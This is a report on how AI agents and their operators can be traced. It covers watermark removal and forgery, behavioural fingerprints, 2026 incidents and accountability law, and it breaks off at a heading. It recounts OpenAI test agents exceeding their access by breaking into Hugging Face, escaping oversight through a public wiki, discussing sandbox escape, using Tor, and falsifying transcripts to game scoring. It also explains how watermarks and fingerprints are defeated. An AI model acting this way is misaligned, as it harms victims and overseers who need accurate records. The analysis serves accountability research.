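*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that an attacker can remove any watermark without a serious loss of quality if two conditions hold. The attacker must be able to judge whether a text is as good a response as the original, and must be able to make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Repeating these changes must also be able to produce a wide range of other good responses fairly quickly.

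The attacker keeps changing the text and rejects any change that makes it worse. The proof relies on marked texts being a small share of all good responses. If they were a large share, the detector would flag many good texts that the model never wrote. An attacker who makes enough changes will therefore almost certainly end up with a good response that is unmarked. The attacker doesn't need to have the key or know which watermark the provider uses.

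The result doesn't have to mean the same as the original. A student with a watermarked essay can use any essay that would get the same grade. Much spam can also change in meaning and still serve its purpose, but an agent's message about a particular order can't.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three watermarks in text from a small Llama model. Average z-scores fell from 6.2 to 1.6, from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated the originals only slightly better.

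#### The reply

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, argue that neither assumption holds well in practice. To test the first, they compared automatic judges of quality with human ones. The best automatic judge scored 77 per cent on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. To test the second, they started from two responses to the same prompt and changed one of them up to 1,000 times. Language models could still match the altered text to its original in all 4,555 tests, so the text had stayed fairly close to where it started.

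The full attack, tested against three watermarks, removed the mark 26 per cent of the time. The success rate fell to about 10 per cent after human reviewers excluded texts that the attack had made worse.

These results show that the theorem is a poor guide to how easily small automatic edits remove a watermark. They are less reassuring about a hostile operator, because the 10 per cent figure averages seven ways of editing, and an operator would use the one that worked best. After human review, the best method succeeded about 49 per cent of the time against one watermark, 23 per cent against another and 18 per cent against the third. The first test is also weaker than it sounds, because a text can lose its watermark and still be recognisably descended from the original. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better automatic judges could make the attack more effective, and models have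 improved greatly since the tests.

Both papers also assume that the attacker has only models weaker than the marked one. Open-weight models can already write a convincing email, and Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that an operator with an unmarked model good enough for the job can have it write the message from scratch.

Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove its watermark completely, but that a full rewrite will. All the agent's text passes through the operator's machine before anyone else sees it, so a hostile operator can rewrite it, though a careless one will usually send it unchanged. Zhang and colleagues accept that even a weak watermark can be useful for tracing exact copies and making misuse less convenient.

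### Forged watermarks

An operator can sometimes get a misleading watermark without breaking the watermarking scheme. If the operator writes a threatening letter and has Claude translate it, the translation carries a genuine watermark. The detector correctly reports that Claude was involved, but a reader could easily conclude that Claude came up with the threat.

Someone can also edit a marked text after the model writes it. If each split of the vocabulary depends on the previous four tokens, replacing one token disturbs at most five of the detector's checks, its own and the next four. If an operator replaces two tokens in the 200-token email, z should fall only from about 4.2 to 4.0. Changing two words can be enough to turn an offer into a refusal or to change the intended recipient of the money.

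A digital signature would expose any edit to the signed text, but a watermark that survives ordinary copying and editing can't. One remedy is to combine a watermark that withstands small changes with a second one that small changes break, as *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) proposes.

A more ambitious forger who collects enough text from the marked model may be able to work out which words the key favours in which contexts, and then write new text that passes the detector. Dathathri and colleagues list such stealing and spoofing among the unsolved weaknesses of generative watermarks. A provider that makes its detector public helps honest recipients, but may also give forgers a way to test their work.

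Forgery would be much more harmful if watermarks encoded accounts. An operator could frame a company by taking a long email from that company's agent, altering a few words and sending it to someone else. The watermark would still identify the company's account, and the operator wouldn't need to steal a password or key. The provider could expose the forgery by comparing the email with its log of the model's output, but if the log had been deleted, the company might have trouble proving its innocence.

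### Open-weight models and missing marks

The software that runs a model applies the watermark, so an operator who runs an open-weight model can choose software that doesn't add one. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing watermarks on such models is difficult. A developer can try to train the watermark into the model, but the operator can train the model further, which may weaken the watermark.

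A watermark can also appear in text from the wrong model. According to *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, researchers have studied how a model trained on another model's output can inherit its watermark. If a laboratory trained an open-weight model on millions of watermarked responses from Claude, traces of Claude's watermark might appear in the new model's output. An investigator could then ask Anthropic about a message that Claude hadn't written. The risk depends on the watermark, since a pattern that changes with every four-token context should be harder to learn than a fixed one.

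A missing watermark is therefore very weak evidence of who or what wrote a text. The text could have come from a person, a model that doesn't watermark its output, or a model that does but whose operator rewrote the output.

### Fingerprints that nobody planted

Detectors such as Pangram look for habits in a model's writing, so they don't need a key. Anthropic mentions AI models' fondness for the word "quietly" and for sentences of the form "not X but Y". These habits can suggest that a machine wrote a text, but they are poor grounds for accusing anyone. Dathathri and colleagues note that such detectors may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often, and that the differences between human and machine text that they rely on may shrink as models improve.

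If an agent answers messages, an investigator can also question it. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy by sending carefully chosen queries and analysing the replies. The paper itself examines whether a website could identify an agent's model only by watching it browse.

#### What the browsing study did

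In the study, 14 models each attempted the same 1,050 tasks. In 600 of them, the agent had to answer a question using Wikipedia, and in the other 450 it had to find a product on Amazon. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes, with their times. All 14 models used the same client software, Midscene.js, which sends screenshots to the model and carries out the actions it chooses.

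They calculated 41 features from each session, such as the average time between clicks, how far down the page the agent scrolled and what share of its clicks were on links. They trained XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, on half the tasks, used a quarter to choose its settings and tested it on the remaining quarter.

The average F1 score across all 14 models was between 73 and 79 per cent, depending on the set of tasks. The headline result of up to 96 per cent was for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 66 and 75 per cent, and the lowest score for any model was 45 per cent. Guessing would score about 7 per cent, so the models clearly have fingerprints, but a site would often name the wrong model.

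The classifier also needs many recorded events to work well. Its average score was 27 per cent after 10 events, 56 per cent after 50 and 72 per cent after 100. An agent that fills in one short form and leaves may not produce enough.

#### What the fingerprint depends on

Lugoloobi and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy on the questions and how easy it was to identify, so the classifier wasn't simply sorting models by ability. It wasn't just recognising the server software either, because it still scored 83 to 84 per cent when they ran three open-weight models on one server program and tested the classifier on another.

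Changing the website or the client software made a much bigger difference:

| What the classifier had to do | Number of models | Average F1 | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify models on familiar tasks | 14 | 73–79% | 7% |
| Identify them on a different set of tasks on the same website | 14 | 41–56% | 7% |
| Identify them on a different website | 14 | 26–30% | 7% |
| Identify models in familiar client software | 6 | 80–83% | 17% |
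| Identify them in different client software | 6 | 10–21% | 17% |
| Identify them after training on both client programs | 6 | 74–81% | 17% |

A classifier trained on Midscene.js did no better than guessing when the same models used Browser Use, and neither did one trained on Browser Use and tested on Midscene.js. The fingerprint is specific to the combination of model and client software. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that the FP-Agent study classified seven browsing agents as whole products, each with its own client software, so it didn't show which model was behind each one.

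The study also included no human visitors and assumed that the site already knew its visitor was an agent. Commercial bot detection often fails to recognise agents.

Models missing from the training data are another difficulty. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and tested whether the classifier could detect that the missing model's sessions were unfamiliar. It usually did better than chance, but not by enough to be reliable. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to recognise when it was in the training data, but when it was left out, the classifier did worse than chance at detecting it as unfamiliar on three of the four sets of tasks. A site whose classifier wasn't trained on a newly released model might therefore attribute that model's visits to an older one.

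#### When the agent changes its behaviour

Timing was the strongest clue, so Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between actions. The classifier's scores fell sharply, but they largely recovered after it was retrained on sessions with similar delays, because it relied more on features such as where the agent clicked and which keys it used.

When four models were also given a standard browsing procedure to follow, with rules such as inspecting results in the order shown and not revisiting pages, the score fell from 92 to 44 per cent. Retraining on agents that followed the procedure raised it to 96 per cent.

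Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that neither change reliably protects an agent from identification. This is fair for popular client software, because a site can run the same software, collect labelled examples and retrain its classifier within seconds. It doesn't carry over to a hostile operator who writes private client software or keeps changing its behaviour. The site can't collect labelled examples from a program it doesn't have, so its classifier is in the same position as the one that did no better than guessing on unfamiliar client software.

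The experiments tested agents that were trying to hide, but not agents that were trying to look like another model. An operator who wanted to implicate a particular provider could study that provider's model as a website would, then adjust their own agent's timing and clicks to match. Nobody has shown how well this would work, but anyone who can measure a fingerprint can try to imitate it, so it would be unwise to accuse a provider on the basis of a fingerprint alone.

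### What to do with a model's name

A watermark such as Claude's, or a browsing fingerprint, looks the same for all of a model's users, so it can identify the model but not the account. Identifying a customer would require a watermark that encodes the account, which Anthropic has ruled out for its current watermark.

Identifying the model behind an agent can still narrow the next search. If a watermark showed that Claude wrote the agent's messages, an investigator who had planted a semantic canary could start with Anthropic and the cloud companies that sell Claude. Otherwise, the investigator would have to ask every provider to search for the canary, and each extra search adds innocent sessions to the list of matches.

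A fingerprint could narrow the search in the same way, but with more risk. If it pointed to the wrong provider, every session the search returned would be unrelated to the agent. Investigators should use the fingerprint to decide which provider to ask first, and ask the others to preserve their records in the meantime.

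## How agent incidents were traced in 2025 and 2026

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, investigators worked from evidence that nobody had planted to trace agents, such as stolen credentials that turned up in two companies' files and visitors' IP addresses published by a wiki. No canary, watermark or agent credential led them to the operator. In three of these incidents the operator was OpenAI, which was training or testing its own models and hadn't tried to disguise where its agents came from.

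### Hugging Face: two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July 2026 that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, but didn't yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI was meanwhile looking into strange behaviour on its own research systems and saw no connection. The technical report that OpenAI published in August allows a fairly full reconstruction:

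| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Traces an alert about network scanning to one of its security tests and lets the test continue |
| 5 July | | Finds an administrator-level break-in on an internal server and takes the server offline |
| 11–13 July | Agents run commands on its production systems | |
| 16 July | Announces the attack | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
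| 19 July | | Receives a new alert about its own systems and links it to the same kind of test |
| 20 July | Replies that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and reports them |
| 21 July | | Announces that its agents were involved |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July, based on a talk the company gave in August. Whichever date is correct, the two companies were in touch for at least three days before they realised they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI had asked about its own data, and answering that question didn't require the companies to compare evidence.

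OpenAI learned of its agents' connection to the attack on Hugging Face during routine cleanup. The agents had stored files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials there and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. It told OpenAI that its own investigation had also found the Organization 1 account, along with the network name of an OpenAI server.

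None of these matches is conclusive alone. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, so someone else could have found them too. OpenAI says only that the matching credentials make it "possible" that there was one incident. The login for the Organization 1 account had also leaked publicly. The server name pointed more directly to OpenAI, although an attacker who knew the name could have left it behind on purpose. Two unrelated attackers would be very unlikely to share all three in the same few days, and OpenAI could check its own records of its agents' actions to see whether it had been framed.

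The credentials worked much like lexical canaries, since Hugging Face and OpenAI could both match them exactly. But nobody had arranged for the two companies to compare them. If OpenAI had deleted the files, the connection might have taken much longer to find.

Hugging Face couldn't have worked out from its own logs which models were responsible. OpenAI's records showed that an unreleased research model was mostly responsible and that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Of the tens of thousands of agents launched in the tests, Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident with METR, counted about 1,200 that used an unauthorised message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's records also needed checking, because agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. According to METR, they did so because they mistakenly believed the test's scoring system would inspect how they had reached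 their answers.

OpenAI took seven days from the end of the attack to recognise that its own agents had taken part. It might have recognised this sooner, or prevented the attack altogether. In May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, and OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its staff had correctly traced the 27 June alert to a test but misjudged how serious it was.

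### The German wiki

DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years when AI agents began using it in May 2026 to exchange answers to timed research questions. Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) dates the first human response to 2 June, when a moderator cleaned up the new pages as spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. They stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

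Outside researchers found the agents' posts on a public wiki in late August 2026. They had started looking for signs of other stray agents after the Hugging Face attack, and had asked the Kimi K3 model to suggest types of website where an agent might leave text. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) published the results on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They could read the agents' posts, but only the operator could see the reasoning behind them. Ars Technica (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* that the researchers had made some educated guesses, including that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

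The posts suggested that an AI developer was running the agents, but not which one. The agents were answering series of questions, usually five, with strict time limits. AI developers set tasks like this to train and test their models, and few other organisations would have a reason to run thousands of agents on them.

#### The names

The agents used more than 3,700 names. About half, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", suggested a connection to OpenAI, according to Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters report, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

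An impostor could easily fake this clue, since anyone can type any name into a wiki. A model can also be wrong about which company made it. The main reason to take the names seriously is that somebody trying to frame OpenAI would want an audience, and this wiki had almost none. More than three months passed between the agents' first posts and the researchers' report, and nobody outside the site had drawn attention to it before then.

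#### The Azure addresses

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that about 98.5 per cent of the roughly 17,000 edits to the wiki came from IP addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure. The wiki recorded these addresses itself, so the agents couldn't simply invent them.

But an impostor could also rent machines from Azure. Suppose an investigator considers ten developers, including OpenAI, equally likely to be responsible. The investigator believes that OpenAI would certainly use Azure for this work and that each of the others would have a 20 per cent chance of using it. Finding Azure addresses would then raise the probability that OpenAI is responsible from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent.

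The number of edits from Azure, nearly 17,000, adds little to this evidence, because one decision about where to run the agents would explain all of them. Microsoft could presumably have identified the customer using each address at the time, but outsiders lacked the records to do so.

#### Page fetches by ChatGPT-User

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the researchers also found related visits from ChatGPT-User, the OpenAI tool that fetches web pages. Even if those visits came from the IP addresses OpenAI publishes for the tool, they wouldn't show that OpenAI was running the agents.

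An impostor could have produced a genuine visit by asking ChatGPT to open the wiki. These visits would be more informative if they came soon after the agents' activity, for example if ChatGPT requested a new page seconds after an agent posted the page's address.

#### Visits from OpenAI's own network

On 21 June, visitors from addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki as a person would. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, and they stopped editing on 22 June. On 26 June, Von Arx and colleagues counted visits from 33 addresses related to OpenAI.

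Traffic from a company's office network is the hardest clue to fake, because an outsider can't ordinarily send it. In this case it is also hard to explain innocently, because no report about the agents had appeared by 21 June, so OpenAI's staff had no obvious reason to read an obscure German wiki unless they had found it through their own work.

However, the visits prove only that somebody at OpenAI was interested. An impostor could have prompted them with an anonymous tip, watched for them in the wiki's public log, and then stopped the agents. That would have taken patience and the money to run thousands of agents for weeks, and it seems much less likely than the simple explanation that OpenAI found its own agents and shut them down. The moderator's deletions are a weaker explanation for the sudden stop, because the agents had responded to earlier deletions by making backup pages.

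The researchers could use this clue only because DSEWiki publishes its visitors' addresses. On most websites, only the owner and the hosting company would have seen them.

#### OpenAI's confirmation

When Reuters published its story on 4 September, OpenAI said it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it hadn't read. The next day it confirmed the "wiki incident", "where our agents wrote to several internet sites", in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduced in full. This was 95 days after the moderator first noticed the agents, but less than two weeks after the researchers did.

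OpenAI had the records and nothing to gain by claiming agents that weren't its own, so there is little reason to doubt its admission. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, noted that the statement didn't address when the company had found out. Reuters's sources said officials had known for weeks, and the visits suggest that some staff knew on 21 June, 76 days before the statement. If so, the difficulty of tracing the agents doesn't explain most of the delay.

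### Traces on urlquery

Researchers learned from the wiki which targets and habits to look for elsewhere. Transluce, an AI research organisation, found similar activity in the public records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens submitted links in its own browser and reports what happens. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) released about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents.

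Services like urlquery complicate tracing because they visit websites on an agent's behalf. When urlquery opened a page for an agent, the request came from urlquery's address, so an address check by the website would have identified only urlquery. To find the agent's own address, an investigator would need any records urlquery kept about who submitted the link.

Transluce directly linked two attempted hacks to the agents from the German wiki, based on shared targets, methods and timing. The first, in May, was against Data USA, which publishes public statistics. The second, on 20 and 21 June, was against the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. Transluce also described a third attempt, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, but did not directly link it to those agents.

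Transluce sees evidence of agents working on tasks starting on 6 March 2026, when one tried several ways to obtain Thai drug-enforcement statistics. In November 2025 there were bursts of simpler requests for Thai government data and figures on theme parks. Transluce calls these weaker evidence and is less confident that the same agents were responsible.

Timing is probably the most persuasive of the three links to the wiki. Similar requests on urlquery, which had numbered in the thousands, fell sharply on the same day as edits to the wiki did. A single operator shutting down its agents would explain both drops, whereas a copycat would have had to know about the wiki in June and stop at the same time. The other two links are weaker because many people want Australian health data and unrelated agents may discover the same technique.

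Timing can't help trace the most recent activity in the same way. Transluce found similar scans as late as 16 September, by which time anyone could have read about the agents' methods and copied them.

The urlquery records connected some scans to the agents on the wiki, which OpenAI had already admitted were its own. Without that admission, the records wouldn't have identified OpenAI. If the connection between the scans and the agents had been wrong, somebody else's activity would have been attributed to OpenAI.

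On 23 September, the day Transluce published its findings, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Transluce thought the announcement probably covered the incident it had found, though it had seen only unsuccessful attempts. Both accounts could be true, because the public scans were incomplete and the agents may have used other routes.

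For *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues spent 48 hours examining public records of the agents' activity, including a web archive that had saved the agents' requests to other sites. They found requests for files that could expose private information, but no proof that those requests had succeeded. Some records had disappeared or were inaccessible, so they couldn't rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data. The public records showed what some agents had attempted, but only the logs of OpenAI and the affected websites could establish the full extent of the activity.

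### Sites that nobody has traced

Volunteers also searched for more message boards. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and had it look for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group that had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites by 10 September, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most finds consisted of a handful of posts, and the volunteers hadn't traced most of the sites to any company.

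Other researchers were more willing to attribute website activity to OpenAI's agents. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described about 30 edits to a high-school chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, which the researchers believed came from the same agents. Axios reported that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki as of 10 September, although OpenAI's statement referred to several sites.

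Matching phrases can show that two sets of posts are related, particularly if the phrases are unusual and the posts discuss the same task. This evidence becomes much less reliable once examples are public. Anyone who downloaded the wiki data after 4 September could imitate the agents, so investigators should give more weight to posts that the website's own records date to before then.

Volunteers who search for habits seen on the German wiki will mainly find agents with those habits. Another company's agents might have left just as many messages in a different style, and this search would miss them. The resulting list therefore can't show how OpenAI compares with other companies.

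Tracing an agent by its API key can implicate the wrong person. Kenneth DeGraff, a researcher, found that agents had collected API keys that other people had left exposed online and used them to query an FBI crime-statistics site. The data was already public, but the keys let the agents get around the site's restrictions on bots. An investigator who looked up a key's registered owner would have found someone who had left the key exposed but had nothing to do with the queries.

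DeGraff also had evidence from a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which had recorded agents requesting one news page tens of thousands of times. Those requests contained the FBI queries and one user's key. Without this accidental record, the key's owner might have had difficulty explaining the traffic.

### Operators with a reason to hide

OpenAI's agents sometimes discussed how to avoid detection, and some used Tor, a network that conceals a user's IP address. But their operator hadn't arranged for them to hide, and almost all of their edits to the wiki still came from Azure. A criminal operator who expects an investigation can plan the whole deployment to avoid one.

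*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis on 4 November 2026, describes one such operator, a person in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents to attack hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The agents stole medical and personal data, with confirmed breaches at universities and emergency-service providers. Acronis couldn't tell whether the operator had any affiliation and presumed the aim was to make money.

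Acronis had an unusually complete view of the operation, with "all elements of its infrastructure laid bare for examination". It could describe the agents' separate roles, the operator's instructions and the models' refusals to help. It also knew that the agents had passed over a Honduran military base because they judged it outside their assignment. The victims' logs would not contain that explanation, so Acronis must have learned much of this from the operator's side. The tracing therefore appears to have depended on the operator leaving systems exposed, not on a provider matching an attack to an account.

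Provider records could have helped with only part of the case. The operator used commercial models to build the infrastructure, but these models refused to find or exploit weaknesses, and some asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator then switched to local models modified to remove their tendency to refuse, and no provider would have had a record of those calls.

The refused requests may still have left useful evidence. When someone asks a hosted model to attack a named organisation, the provider's log records the request whether or not the model complies. A provider that kept the log could connect the account to the target, even if a local model later carried out the attack.

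In the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, by contrast, the group used Claude for the attacks themselves, so Anthropic could begin with its own records. In both cases, the investigators saw something that the operator presumably hadn't meant them to see, so these cases are a poor guide to how often hostile operators get caught. An operator who uses only local models, secures the machines and leaves no recognisable link between attacks may never appear in a public report, or may appear only as an unidentified attacker.

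Forged evidence also has a small precedent. In June 2024, a viral post on X seemed to expose a Russian propaganda account through an error message showing that it had run out of credit for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) concluded that the supposed error message couldn't have come from its models and that the activity probably originated in the United States. The same X account had used OpenAI's models to write earlier posts, so a search for any connection to OpenAI would have found one, and OpenAI had to examine the message itself to discover that it was fake.

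### Comparing the cases

OpenAI was both the provider and the operator in the Hugging Face, German wiki and urlquery cases. Once it recognised the agents, nobody had to connect a customer account to a real person, so investigators avoided the problems of stolen accounts, false names and illegal resellers. These cases are good evidence that a company can identify its own agents, but they provide little evidence about whether it could identify a hostile customer.

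The researchers also had more time than an investigation into a customer might allow. The agents on the German wiki mostly stopped on 22 June. If they had belonged to an ordinary API customer, a provider with a 30-day limit would have deleted that day's prompts by 22 July, and one with a 55-day limit by 16 August. The researchers found the wiki in late August. Unless the provider had flagged the calls or kept them for another reason, the researchers would have had convincing clues but no prompts to compare them with.

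The Hugging Face investigation was fast enough for either limit only because the victim noticed the intrusion quickly and OpenAI happened to contact it about the stolen credentials. An organisation that discovers an intrusion months later can't count on the same circumstances.

In each case with a confirmed operator, the decisive evidence came from internal records that a company searched itself or that the operator left exposed. Outsiders found the activity on the German wiki and urlquery and made a strong case that OpenAI was responsible, but they needed the company to settle the question. Where no company came forward, the only evidence was a set of similar posts.

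| Case | Who noticed first | What pointed to the operator | Who confirmed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Credentials, a storage account and a server name found in both investigations | OpenAI | 7 days from the end of the attack |
| German wiki | A moderator, who treated the posts as spam | Agents' names, Azure addresses, page fetches and visits from OpenAI's network | OpenAI | 95 days from the moderator's first clean-up |
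| Australian health-statistics site | Unclear; Transluce and the Australian government went public on the same day | Targets, methods and timing shared with the wiki agents | OpenAI, in a statement that probably covers this incident | About 3 months from the attempts |
| Other wikis and text-sharing sites | Mostly volunteers | Similar names, phrases and tasks | Nobody, for most sites | Unresolved on 10 September 2026 |
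| BOSSAI | Acronis, among public reports | The operator's exposed systems | Acronis | Weeks, by Acronis's account |

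## What accountability rules can rest on

The law can require companies to report incidents, check who their customers are, mark what their models write, or keep the kind of records that settled the confirmed cases. Each of these duties is only as reliable as the tracing mechanism it depends on.

### The main legal duties

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed its timetable when it took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The postponed EU dates below come from Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

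| Duty | Who must comply | Evidence it depends on | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: keep automatic logs | Makers and professional users of high-risk systems | Their own records | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for safety components of other products |
| EU: mark AI output | Makers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Watermarks and similar marks | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones |
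| EU: report serious incidents | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The developer's own monitoring | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California (SB 53): report critical safety incidents | Developers of frontier models | The developer's own monitoring | 1 January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act): report safety incidents | Large developers of frontier models | The developer's own monitoring | 1 January 2027 |
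| US proposal: identify foreign customers | Cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Identity checks | Proposed in January 2024 |

#### Logs

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must record events automatically. The company that puts the system on the market and the organisation that uses it must each keep any logs they control for at least six months.

"High-risk" mostly means a list of uses such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and border control. The list doesn't include collecting price quotes or breaking into servers, so no logging duty applies to most of the agents discussed so far.

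The AI Act's logging duty also covers the weaker kind of record, a log that the operator holds and can edit. It doesn't apply to the company hosting the model unless that company also supplies the high-risk system. Six months of logs would greatly help an honest bank or hospital work out what went wrong, but an operator willing to break into a company's network is unlikely to keep an accurate log of the break-in just because the Act requires one.

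#### Marks

The marking rule requires that software can detect AI output as artificial. It doesn't require the mark to identify an account, so a provider can comply with a watermark that is the same for every customer. The rule also applies to open-source systems, although the Act exempts them from many of its other requirements. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch the watermark off, and the authorities would have to find that person by some other means before enforcing anything.

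Another rule in the Act comes closer to making agents identify themselves. If an AI system deals directly with people, companies must design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The rule covers an agent that emails a supplier's sales team, but the Act has no equivalent for an agent that sends requests to the supplier's web server.

#### Incident reports

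California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "without undue delay". Makers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to report, usually within 15 days, but it can have little effect until the Act's definition of high-risk applies in December 2027.

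These periods start when the company learns of the incident, so the tracing has to come first. OpenAI took seven days from the end of the attack on Hugging Face to recognise its own agents. Under a 72-hour limit starting at that recognition, it could have reported ten days after the attack ended and still been on time. A company that monitors its agents less will also discover fewer incidents to report. Starting the period when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident would remove some of the advantage of weak monitoring, but it would lead to disputes about when that was.

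The definitions are also narrow. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack on a company's servers that hurts nobody must qualify another way, for example because the model deceived its developer and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A customer who misuses a hosted model has no duty under these laws to report itself.

#### Customer checks

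The US Commerce Department's proposal would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers do the same. A company can't tell who is foreign without asking, so domestic customers would have to answer some questions too.

The proposal covers services on which customers can run software they choose. It would therefore apply to an operator who rents hardware to run an open-weight model, an arrangement that otherwise leaves no provider record. It arguably wouldn't apply to one who only sends prompts to a hosted model. An operator could still avoid the check by owning the hardware, using a straw customer, or renting from a company outside American control.

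### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of the AI Act's enforcement powers involves two companies that have already admitted their agents were responsible for the incidents. The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

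As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A company that breaks the rules could be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

The main dispute is whether the Act applies. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies were testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Its drafters had planned trials in mind, so it is debatable whether an accidental escape counts as such testing.

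The requests may matter more for tracing than the incidents do. They partly concern how companies monitor the use of their models. If the Commission decides that such monitoring is part of a developer's duty to reduce risk, EU law would come close to requiring model providers to keep searchable records.

Knowing who was involved doesn't settle who should pay. In Anthropic's three cases, the testing firm Irregular had mistakenly left machines connected to the internet. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that one of the models uploaded a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Neither company answered Martin's questions about whether the victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch.

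### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court to establish that an AI agent may not use its shop covertly and against its wishes. The dispute concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, the servers return instructions about where to go next, and the user's own browser sends the requests to Amazon.

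Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't welcome in Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law.

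#### The arguments

In its public statement, Amazon argued that anyone who shops on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. In court, it also argued that the assistant's actions were Perplexity's own because Perplexity's servers directed it (summarised by ZwillGen).

Perplexity replied that customers have a right to an assistant, human or otherwise. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it also said that users' login details stayed on their own devices and that Amazon mainly wanted to keep showing users ads. Perplexity also had a practical reason to leave the label out, because Amazon had already said it would refuse the assistant.

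#### The rulings

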